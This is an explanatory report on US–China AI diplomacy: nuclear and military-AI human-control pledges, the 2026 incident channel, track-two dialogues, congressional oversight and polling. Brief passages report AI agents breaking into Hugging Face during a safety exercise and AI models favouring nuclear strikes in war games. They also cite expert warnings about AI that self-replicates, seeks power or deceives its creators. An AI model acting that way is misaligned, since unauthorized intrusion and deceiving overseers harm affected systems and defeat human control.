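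China gained some prestige. Its officials met the Americans as equals and used the talks to attack export controls. But the Americans used them to criticize Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing got no relief from the controls. The prestige was a minor concession if the talks helped to secure the nuclear statement, though nobody outside the two governments knows whether they did.

Verification is a more serious problem, because satellites cannot show whether software or an officer would authorize a launch. Neither government offered the other access to its command systems, and neither is likely to.

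Sullivan's view that no one was about to hand over control partly answers this objection. Leaders have strong reasons to keep that control, and an authoritarian ruler who fears rivals may have even more. The United States also gave up no weapons on the basis of China's word, so a Chinese breach would leave it no weaker than if the statement had never been made. But if neither side intended to hand over control, the statement removed little immediate danger.

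The pledge also allows harder cases. Suppose an AI warning system tells a leader that missiles will land in ten minutes, recommends an immediate strike, and is wrong. If the leader accepts the advice, a human has still made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that AI models tend to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games, so bad advice is a reasonable concern. The American policy of 2022 covers actions that inform the decision as well as the decision itself, but China agreed only to human control of the decision.

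### A pledge from a departing president

Biden met Xi eleven days after Trump won back the presidency. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) argued that initiatives launched under a lame-duck president "have little value". Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement.

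This would have been a strong democratic objection if Biden had used his last weeks to relax chip controls or promise inspections of American laboratories. Voters had just chosen Trump, whose views on China were different, and he would have had to honour the concession or break it. The Lima statement did not bind Trump, and the policy behind it predated the election. Its timing was more of a problem for the talks, which would continue only if the next administration wanted them.

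RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, warned after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks (RSIS 2024). Trump took office in January 2025, and the United States and China are not known to have held a second round that year. Biden and Xi had never set a timetable or created a permanent office for the talks, so Trump could let them lapse without cancelling anything.

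The nuclear statement could survive this neglect more easily because each government could follow it without meeting the other, and section 1638 remained American law whatever happened to the talks. A channel for warning about AI accidents would be useless if neglected, because each side has to answer when the other calls. Official talks on AI resumed only when Trump and Xi began their own dialogue in 2026, which led to their understanding on military AI that November.

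## The Trump–Xi AI dialogue and the 2026 understanding on military AI

In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI accidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made by AI. This understanding would cover far more than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. The main public evidence for it, however, is a television interview.

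### The incident channel

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Bessent, the administration's lead official on relations with China, said afterwards that the two countries would discuss how to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor's *Debatable*. He spent much of the weekend before Xi's return visit in September working with Chinese officials on the channel for the talks.

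Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 25 September. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that surpass human intelligence. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

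Two days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). A warning channel was easy to reconcile with that position because it places no limits on American developers.

The governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts interviewed by VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental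 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. A similar attack on a Chinese company would probably fit Triolo's description but might not fit Chan's.

Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A president can open a hotline without Congress, but a general federal requirement that companies report incidents would probably need a statute. American officials cannot warn Beijing about an accident they don't know about, so Congress may have more influence over the channel than the lack of a vote on it suggests. Companies would also want to know how much of what they reported could reach China, and Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides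 protect sensitive information.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described his plans for the next summit. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

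### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding to CNBC in three ways, as The Straits Times reported:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

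The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. The table applies the two readings to hypothetical cases.

| Case | Any military decision | Major military actions only |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's guns fire automatically at an incoming missile | Barred, unless switching the system on counts as involvement | Probably allowed |
| An AI system reroutes fuel trucks on its own | Barred | Allowed |
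| An AI system starts a large cyberattack on its own | Barred | Barred |
| An officer approves a list of AI-chosen targets in seconds | Allowed | Allowed |

Bessent probably meant the narrower version, because navies already use automatic defences against missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. The last case is a problem for both versions, since "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He said China's military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its adversaries do, which would leave officers less time to question the AI's recommendations.

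### What the other accounts contain

| Account | What it contains about AI |
|---|---|
| Xinhua's report of the meeting, 19 November | Xi says both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |
| Declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, 19 November | Nothing |
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Both leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions |
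| Trump at the White House, 20 November | He and Xi will "do some joint guardrails" |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the call for human control to Xi and does not record Trump's answer. It mentions neither military AI nor the incident channel. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September, so they were not a new concession.

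Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. But *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) summarizes the declaration's four points as UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear risks, and the immunity of state officials.

Trump's remarks support Bessent only in part. He said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create guardrails together. He didn't say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). His remarks sound like a plan for a future agreement, whereas Bessent described one the leaders had already reached. A White House social media account posted Bessent's words. But when the Epoch Times asked the White House for more about the agreement,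 it received no reply before publication, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

At least two things could plausibly explain why Bessent's account differs from Beijing's. Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, which Bessent then turned into a rule for armed forces. Or the leaders may have discussed military AI specifically and Beijing chose not to publicize it. Beijing's silence is weak evidence against Bessent, because its first account of the 2024 Biden meeting also left out a point about military AI that its spokesperson published hours later. But in 2024 the two governments eventually published nearly matching sentences. Without a similar statement from Beijing this time, nobody outside the talks can tell whether China accepted a rule on military AI.

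### Would Congress have to be told?

The understanding is almost certainly a political commitment without legal force. A spoken promise between leaders can legally bind their countries if they intend it to, but nothing Bessent said suggests that Trump and Xi intended this. He said what humans and machines "should" do, and he mentioned no standard for judging whether either country had complied. If the understanding were binding, the Case–Zablocki Act would require the State Department to put its substance in writing and report it to Congress.

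The administration arguably still has to report the understanding, because the Act also covers non-binding instruments likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. Bessent counted the understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip, so the administration could hardly call it trivial. The Act also includes instruments that governments have "otherwise finalized", so a signature isn't required. Exempting spoken promises would let a president keep almost any political commitment from Congress by never writing it down.

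However, "instrument" normally means a document, and the Act requires only binding oral promises to be put in writing. The administration could also invoke the exemption for instruments that operate under the Defense Department's authorities. That argument would be weak for now, because the president made the promise and the Treasury secretary announced it. It would be stronger if the Pentagon negotiated detailed rules with China's military.

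Under current law, the understanding probably does not have to be reported unless there is a written record of it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could test this by requesting the text under the Act. If the State Department replied that there was no text, Congress would at least learn that the understanding was only oral.

The incident channel is a clearer case. Officials would have to agree on contacts, languages, and types of incident, and they would almost certainly write this down. If civilian agencies ran the channel, the document would probably be reportable. The new arrangements for military crisis communications would more easily fall under the defence exemption.

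### Is it a limit on arms?

Under the arms-limits clause, the understanding would have to go to Congress only if it obligated the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way.

A broad ban on autonomous decisions could be militarily significant. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. If the United States could not let weapons choose their own targets, it might have to redesign or give up some of the systems the command would use. A rule that disabled a class of weapons would be hard to distinguish from a limit on armaments.

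But the understanding sets no ceiling on weapons, and Trump could describe it as a rule of conduct, like the 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents between warships, which Richard Nixon did not send to Congress for approval. The narrower reading would change little, because American commanders already decide whether to start major operations. Above all, a non-binding promise does not "obligate" the United States to do anything. The clause therefore almost certainly does not apply, though it could if the two governments turned the promise into a binding agreement that covered particular weapons.

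Bessent also reported a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The leaders announced no binding limits on warheads, which would need approval from Congress.

### Democrats asked for more

Many Democrats wanted Trump to talk to Xi about AI. On 18 September Meeks and 28 other House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They complained that the two leading AI countries had "no reliable means to inform one another" of dangers. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four aims:

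- shared safety standards and red lines;
- a permanent crisis channel, which would also handle reports of unusual events;
- action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties;
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety.

A week later Trump and Xi agreed to something close to the second aim. The letter shows that Trump faced little risk of opposition from Democrats on this point. It doesn't prove that they persuaded him, since American officials were already discussing the channel with China.

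Seventeen Democratic senators went further on 23 September and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement. It would cover the testing and monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. The understanding Bessent described includes a version of the human control they requested but no known verification. A treaty would need the support of 67 senators, far more than the 17 who made the request.

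Semafor concluded that the debate did not divide neatly along party lines. In May the Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. The Republican James Lankford supported the administration's plan because both countries faced threats from the technology.

### The quarrel over the summit

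Senators argued more about the September summit as a whole. Steve Daines, a Republican from Montana, praised it for steadying relations between the two largest economies but warned that the United States must keep its lead in AI. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store" in return for limited promises on farm goods and minerals, according to IANS.

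Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, criticized Republican senators for blocking a bipartisan resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad while Xi was in the country. He also joined Republicans including Chuck Grassley, Ted Cruz and Lankford in a letter asking Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities. IANS's account of the letter mentions no demand to suspend AI talks if Xi refused. Lankford evidently saw no contradiction between supporting an AI dialogue and complaining about religious persecution, and it is easier to keep doing both when neither depends on the other.

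After Shenzhen, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called Trump's three-way summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing to America's adversaries, The Korea Times reported. His attack on the meeting does not show that he opposed human control of military AI.

Congress was also considering two bills, introduced in June by Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the American military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November. Enacting such rules would make at least the American half of the Shenzhen understanding more secure, because they would bind the Pentagon regardless of what Xi had agreed to.

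### After the midterms

Republicans lost control of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Two days later Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the AI dialogue with China should continue during the new Congress. He said the Chinese Communist Party did not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

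Analysts told Reuters that Trump went to Shenzhen hoping to improve his standing after the defeat. Biden's 2024 statement also followed an election his party had lost, but Biden was about to leave office, while Trump has two more years to carry out what he agreed to. The election did not directly limit Trump's power over the talks, since neither the channel nor the understanding needed a vote.

The new majority can make it harder for Trump to keep the details private. Meeks would normally become chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee in January and could then call hearings on how the channel works and who answers it. Democrats will also have more influence over budgets and could make regular reports a condition of funding the necessary staff. They could write a law requiring companies to report AI accidents, but Trump could veto it.

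Trump might accept a modest version. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he rejected any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Some Democrats want much more. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who had signed the September letter, called on Congress in November to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. A Democratic majority could support the channel but still be divided over what any wider agreement should contain.

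Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the new Congress sits. Their trade truce runs until 10 January, so they will probably have to divide their attention between tariffs and AI. A joint text on military AI from that meeting would settle whether Beijing shares Bessent's view of what happened in Shenzhen.

### Could only a hawk have agreed to this?

Nixon had built his career on anti-communism before he visited Beijing in 1972, and people often cite the visit to argue that hawks can make agreements that doves cannot. Opponents find it harder to call a hawk weak, and voters may assume that he would make a concession only for a good reason. On this view, Trump could agree to limits on military AI that Republicans would have rejected from Biden or another Democrat.

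Some of the evidence fits. In 2024 some Republicans protested when Biden renewed even a narrow science agreement with China, while in 2026 Republicans such as Lankford and Daines supported Trump's diplomacy. But party loyalty would produce the same pattern. Biden's renewal also came weeks before he left office, which gave Republicans a separate reason to object.

Trump's reputation for toughness was also fading by the autumn of 2026. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged the administration to avoid strategic concessions. In November, The American Conservative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin End Summit With ‘Joint Declaration of Peace’* described his comments about Xi and Putin as "consistently dovish" and said he had dodged questions about an alleged Chinese espionage plot involving Nvidia's former chief executive. If Republicans supported him mainly because he was tough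 on China, his warmth towards Xi should have cost him some of that support. The favourable comments from Daines in September suggest that party mattered more, although a few senators are too small a sample to prove it.

The comparison with Biden also shows how little Trump has asked Congress to accept. Biden's promise about nuclear weapons met hardly any opposition, so a Democrat could probably have set up the incident channel too. In Shenzhen, Trump accepted no verification, and his administration had just tightened its chip restrictions. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries.

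A mutual pause in AI development, which the 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to consider, would be a much better test. It would cost American companies money and risk the lead that Trump and Bessent say the country must keep. Republicans might trust Trump more than a Democratic president to negotiate one, but he has shown no interest in doing so.

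## Unofficial AI dialogues with Chinese scientists and officials

Private experts from the United States and China had been discussing military uses of AI for more than four years before the two governments held their first official meeting on AI in May 2024. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings track two talks, or track 1.5 talks if serving officials also attend. The participants cannot commit a government to anything, so no legislature has to approve what they do, but their ideas can still end up in official agreements.

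### What private experts can do

When a professor suggests a concession in talks, the professor's government can disown it, but the other side may treat the same suggestion from a diplomat as an offer. David Edelman, a former American official, takes part in a dialogue run by Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results of such talks, and that officials have little time for the hundred hours of discussion or the fifty-page studies that a technical subject may need.

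Private experts can also work out what each side means by its terms. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams began a glossary with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than negotiating shared ones. Negotiators can use the comparison to see where both governments might accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

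Experts can also carry messages. An American who meets Chinese officials can tell them what worries the US government and bring back their reaction, without either government putting anything on record. This works only if the listener thinks the messenger knows what a government is thinking, which is one reason to include former officials. The risk is that a listener may mistake a private opinion for official policy.

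### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings proposed the dialogue in July 2019 to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first round took place that October. The teams have since met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Funding came from the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles. More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, has led the American team in recent years.

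Participants explained their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. If each side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, both may cut corners on safety to keep up. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the memos weakened this argument for haste. Later the participants played war games designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution. Her scenarios involved an accident that either country could have caused, and Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

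The participants published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. They have since released research reports and, in August 2024, a glossary. In 2026 they were trying to clarify what "loss of control" over AI means and discussing the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Brookings says the dialogue is meant to support both governments, but the public does not know what its members have told officials.

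### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus more on extreme risks from advanced AI than on its military use. The scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and later became an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* also lists a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, for the forum's operating expenses.

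The participants have published a statement after every meeting.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No development of AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and more research on verification |
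| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests before and after release, and red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London statement was the most urgent. It warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

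IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice, they presented their statement to a group of policymakers. These accounts mention no similar session with American officials or members of Congress, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States.

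### The company meetings in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarizes its report. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

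The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that specializes in the Middle East, convened the talks. According to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to highlight the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of widely used AI models. The newsletter Ben's Bites reported that White House, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings. What the participants told these officials afterwards is not public, and it is unclear who paid for the talks.

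One participant told the Financial Times that further meetings would focus on technical proposals for making AI fit each society's laws and norms. The group is not known to have published a joint statement, and it is unclear whether the meetings continued into 2026.

### Did governments listen?

Kahl said in January 2025 that experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions and were proud that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had endorsed the principle in their 2024 statement. Forrest went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing is consistent with a link between the dialogue and the statement, because Brookings had reported the experts' agreement months before the presidents met.

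But human control was already American policy when Kahl was still at the Pentagon, so the dialogue probably got the idea from the American government. The experts may have had more influence on Beijing, which changed its position, but so far that claim rests on the word of a participant and a funder. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, described the presidents' consensus without crediting the dialogue.

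Brookings also said that its discretion would help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. But four years of private discussion apparently did not prepare officials well for their talks in 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the official talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

In the same essay, Sun suggested extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and using track two talks to define which ones. He thought Donald Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president made this easier. The understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit also went beyond nuclear weapons. Chinese experts were discussing something similar beforehand, but no public evidence connects their proposal to what the leaders said.

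The influence of IDAIS is just as hard to establish. It reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but this didn't commit them to anything, and neither government has banned the systems listed in it. Chinese leaders also have their own advisers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of AI that improves itself. He did not sign the Shanghai statement.

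### Whom do the participants answer to?

Voters did not choose these experts and cannot remove them. The same is true of any professor who advises a government, but these experts also give officials of a rival state an impression of what Americans might accept.

A fairly small circle of people and funders is involved in these dialogues. The Berggruen Institute helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Its magazine, Noema, published the Venice statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Fu Ying has been prominent in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and signed three of the IDAIS statements. A few people and foundations can therefore influence which dangers both dialogues discuss.

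Some participants and funders have commercial interests. The signatories in Shanghai included a researcher at Anthropic, an adviser to xAI and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Such people may be sincerely worried about AI and still prefer rules their own companies can easily meet. Forrest's mining company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore to China, which gives him a stake in calm relations. This does not show that he influenced the discussions, but a legislator weighing their conclusions would want to know about his stake.

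Chinese participants may also answer to their government. Tsinghua is a state university, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Americans may therefore hear something close to the official line, while Beijing can hear a wide range of American opinions, including those of former officials. But the Chinese participants do not all repeat the official line. At the Brookings event they described a fierce debate in China over whether AI will soon match human abilities in general. Their ties to the state also make them more useful as messengers.

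Even careful participants can disclose too much. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that talks on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or unintentionally reveal what existing ones can do. Company staff pose a greater risk than most professors because they know more unpublished details.

Defenders of track two talks reply that the talks bind nobody, and that a government that adopts an idea from them must still get whatever approval the agreement's form requires. They also argue that confidentiality lets participants speak frankly. Meserole says it helped the two teams build trust, and Chinese experts in particular could risk their careers by speaking freely in public. These are good reasons not to interfere with exchanges of ideas. They are less convincing when the result is a political commitment between two leaders, which needs no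 vote, because private experts may then have had more say over the text than any member of Congress.

### The Logan Act and foreign-agent registration

American law does little to restrain private diplomacy, although the Logan Act prohibits unauthorized diplomacy over a dispute with the United States and dealings with a foreign government that are meant to defeat American measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Critics invoked the act against the 47 senators who wrote to Iran's leaders. It is named after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor who went to Paris on his own initiative to make peace while France and the United States were fighting an undeclared war at sea.

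Read literally, the Logan Act might cover an American who advised Chinese officials on how to defeat chip controls. A scientist who urged them to keep AI under human control would be at much less risk of prosecution, since the two governments say they agree on that. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Act, in 1803 and 1852, and neither case went to trial. A federal judge suggested in 1964 that the Act's wording might be unconstitutionally vague.

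The Act's most prominent recent target was John Kerry, who met Javad Zarif again after leaving office. Trump said Kerry should be prosecuted. Geoffrey Berman, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, later wrote that the Justice Department had pressed his office to investigate Kerry, but that the office declined to bring charges.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and disclose their payments. An American who attends a dialogue and speaks only for himself does not have to register, and the Act exempts genuine academic and scientific work that is not political. The Act could apply if he later lobbied Congress at Beijing's request.

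Even then, he might face few consequences. In 2022 the Justice Department sued the casino owner Steve Wynn to make him register. It alleged that he had passed Trump a request from Chinese officials to return an exiled Chinese businessman. Wynn denied acting for Beijing. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the department could not force him to register because any such work had ended years before. In February 2025 the Attorney General limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

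### Practical safeguards

Organizers can be more open without publishing everything that participants say. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs off-the-record talks on the digital economy with a Chinese partner. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) still lists both delegations and their recommendations. A reasonable minimum for AI dialogues would be to:

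- disclose who paid and how much, along with the participants' employers and financial interests;
- publish a summary of the subjects and any points of agreement, without saying who made which remark;
- check the agenda in advance for technical information that could help someone build a dangerous system;
- offer the same briefing to the administration and to senior members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees.

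IDAIS already publishes its statements and the affiliations of most signatories. The Geneva meetings, as reported, met almost none of these conditions. Briefing both parties matters especially when a former official leads the delegation, as Kahl does, because the administration's supporters may otherwise suspect it of running a rival foreign policy. Chinese participants might speak less freely if they knew Congress would hear about the discussion, although withholding the speakers' names would reduce this problem.

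None of this needs a new law. Foundations could make the conditions part of their grants. Companies that pay for their own staff to attend do not depend on such grants, so members of Congress would have to ask them what they discussed and with whom.

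## What American and European publics say about cooperating with China on AI

Two polls that YouGov conducted in 2026 give opposite impressions of whether Americans want to cooperate with China on AI. In September, 85 percent of registered voters preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over advancing AI as fast as possible. In May, only 10 percent of adults thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies. Most of the difference comes from the questions YouGov asked.

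### Reducing dangers and sharing research

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media, which also paid for the New START poll, commissioned the September survey. YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters between 10 and 14 September, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to China Review News (2026), a Hong Kong news agency, voters could choose either to manage AI risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, or to put rapid progress first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's headline presents the 85 percent who chose the first option as support for working with China on AI risks, though that option also included managing the risks responsibly.

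A voter who wanted careful development at home and no dealings with Beijing would probably have picked the first package, so the 85 percent includes some people who oppose racing but don't support cooperation. A better measure of support for cooperation is the 79 percent who said that working with China against catastrophic threats was in the interest of American national security. But that question covered nuclear weapons and bioterrorism as well as AI, and some people may have been thinking mainly of the first two. On a more specific proposal, 82 percent wanted the two countries to agree on safety rules that would make it harder to create dangerous pathogens with new technology.

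The May survey, YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), covered 1,068 adult citizens between 18 and 22 May. YouGov asked whether American companies "should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies". Ten percent said they should, 53 percent said they should not, and 36 percent were not sure. YouGov did not mention any danger that sharing might reduce, and "research" could include both published safety tests and a company's most valuable secrets. When YouGov asked the same question about medical research, 39 percent were in favour, so many Americans who support sharing medical research with Chinese companies evidently do not support sharing AI research.

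Other surveys show the same reluctance to hand over technology. In March 2026, Ipsos polled 1,025 adults for the public radio network NPR and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. Montanaro (2026) reports in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* that seven in ten wanted to ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, though most respondents opposed a large cut in trade with the country. In May 2026, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that favours tighter limits on trade with China, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov and found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips.

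Binding limits also have some support. In a University of Maryland survey, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support had been 81 percent in 2024. Respondents first considered arguments for and against, including the warning that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway, so the result shows what people may think after a short debate that most voters never hear. The proposal was for a worldwide treaty, and people might answer differently about a deal with China alone.

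| Proposal | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Work with China against nuclear, AI and biological catastrophes | 79% say it serves US security | China Review News |
| A treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 74% in favour | University of Maryland |
| Sales of sensitive technology to China | 7 in 10 would prohibit them | Montanaro |
| Sharing AI research with Chinese companies | 10% in favour, 53% against | YouGov |

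A person could give the majority answer in every row without contradiction. An accident hotline would fit these opinions well. A deal that traded American chips for Chinese accident warnings would include something most Americans oppose. Joint testing might too, if it required companies to show their unpublished work to Chinese institutes.

### Safety and leadership at the same time

Most Americans want both AI safety and leadership over China, though American politicians often present them as alternatives. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, 9 percent chose speed, and 11 percent were unsure. In the same poll, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered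 both questions, at least 59 percent wanted both the rules and the lead.

Estimates of how much Americans care about leading in AI depend on which answers pollsters count. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77 percent. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes the public's answer as "a resounding yes". In its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but only 37 percent gave it a 10. The two surveys mostly agree, although RAND's makes the public sound much keener on the race.

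When pollsters ask about several aims separately, respondents rate safety highest. In a poll released in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast.

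Americans also accept some delay for safety. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted AI companies in the United States to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The standards question did not mention China, so respondents may not have considered who would benefit from the delay.

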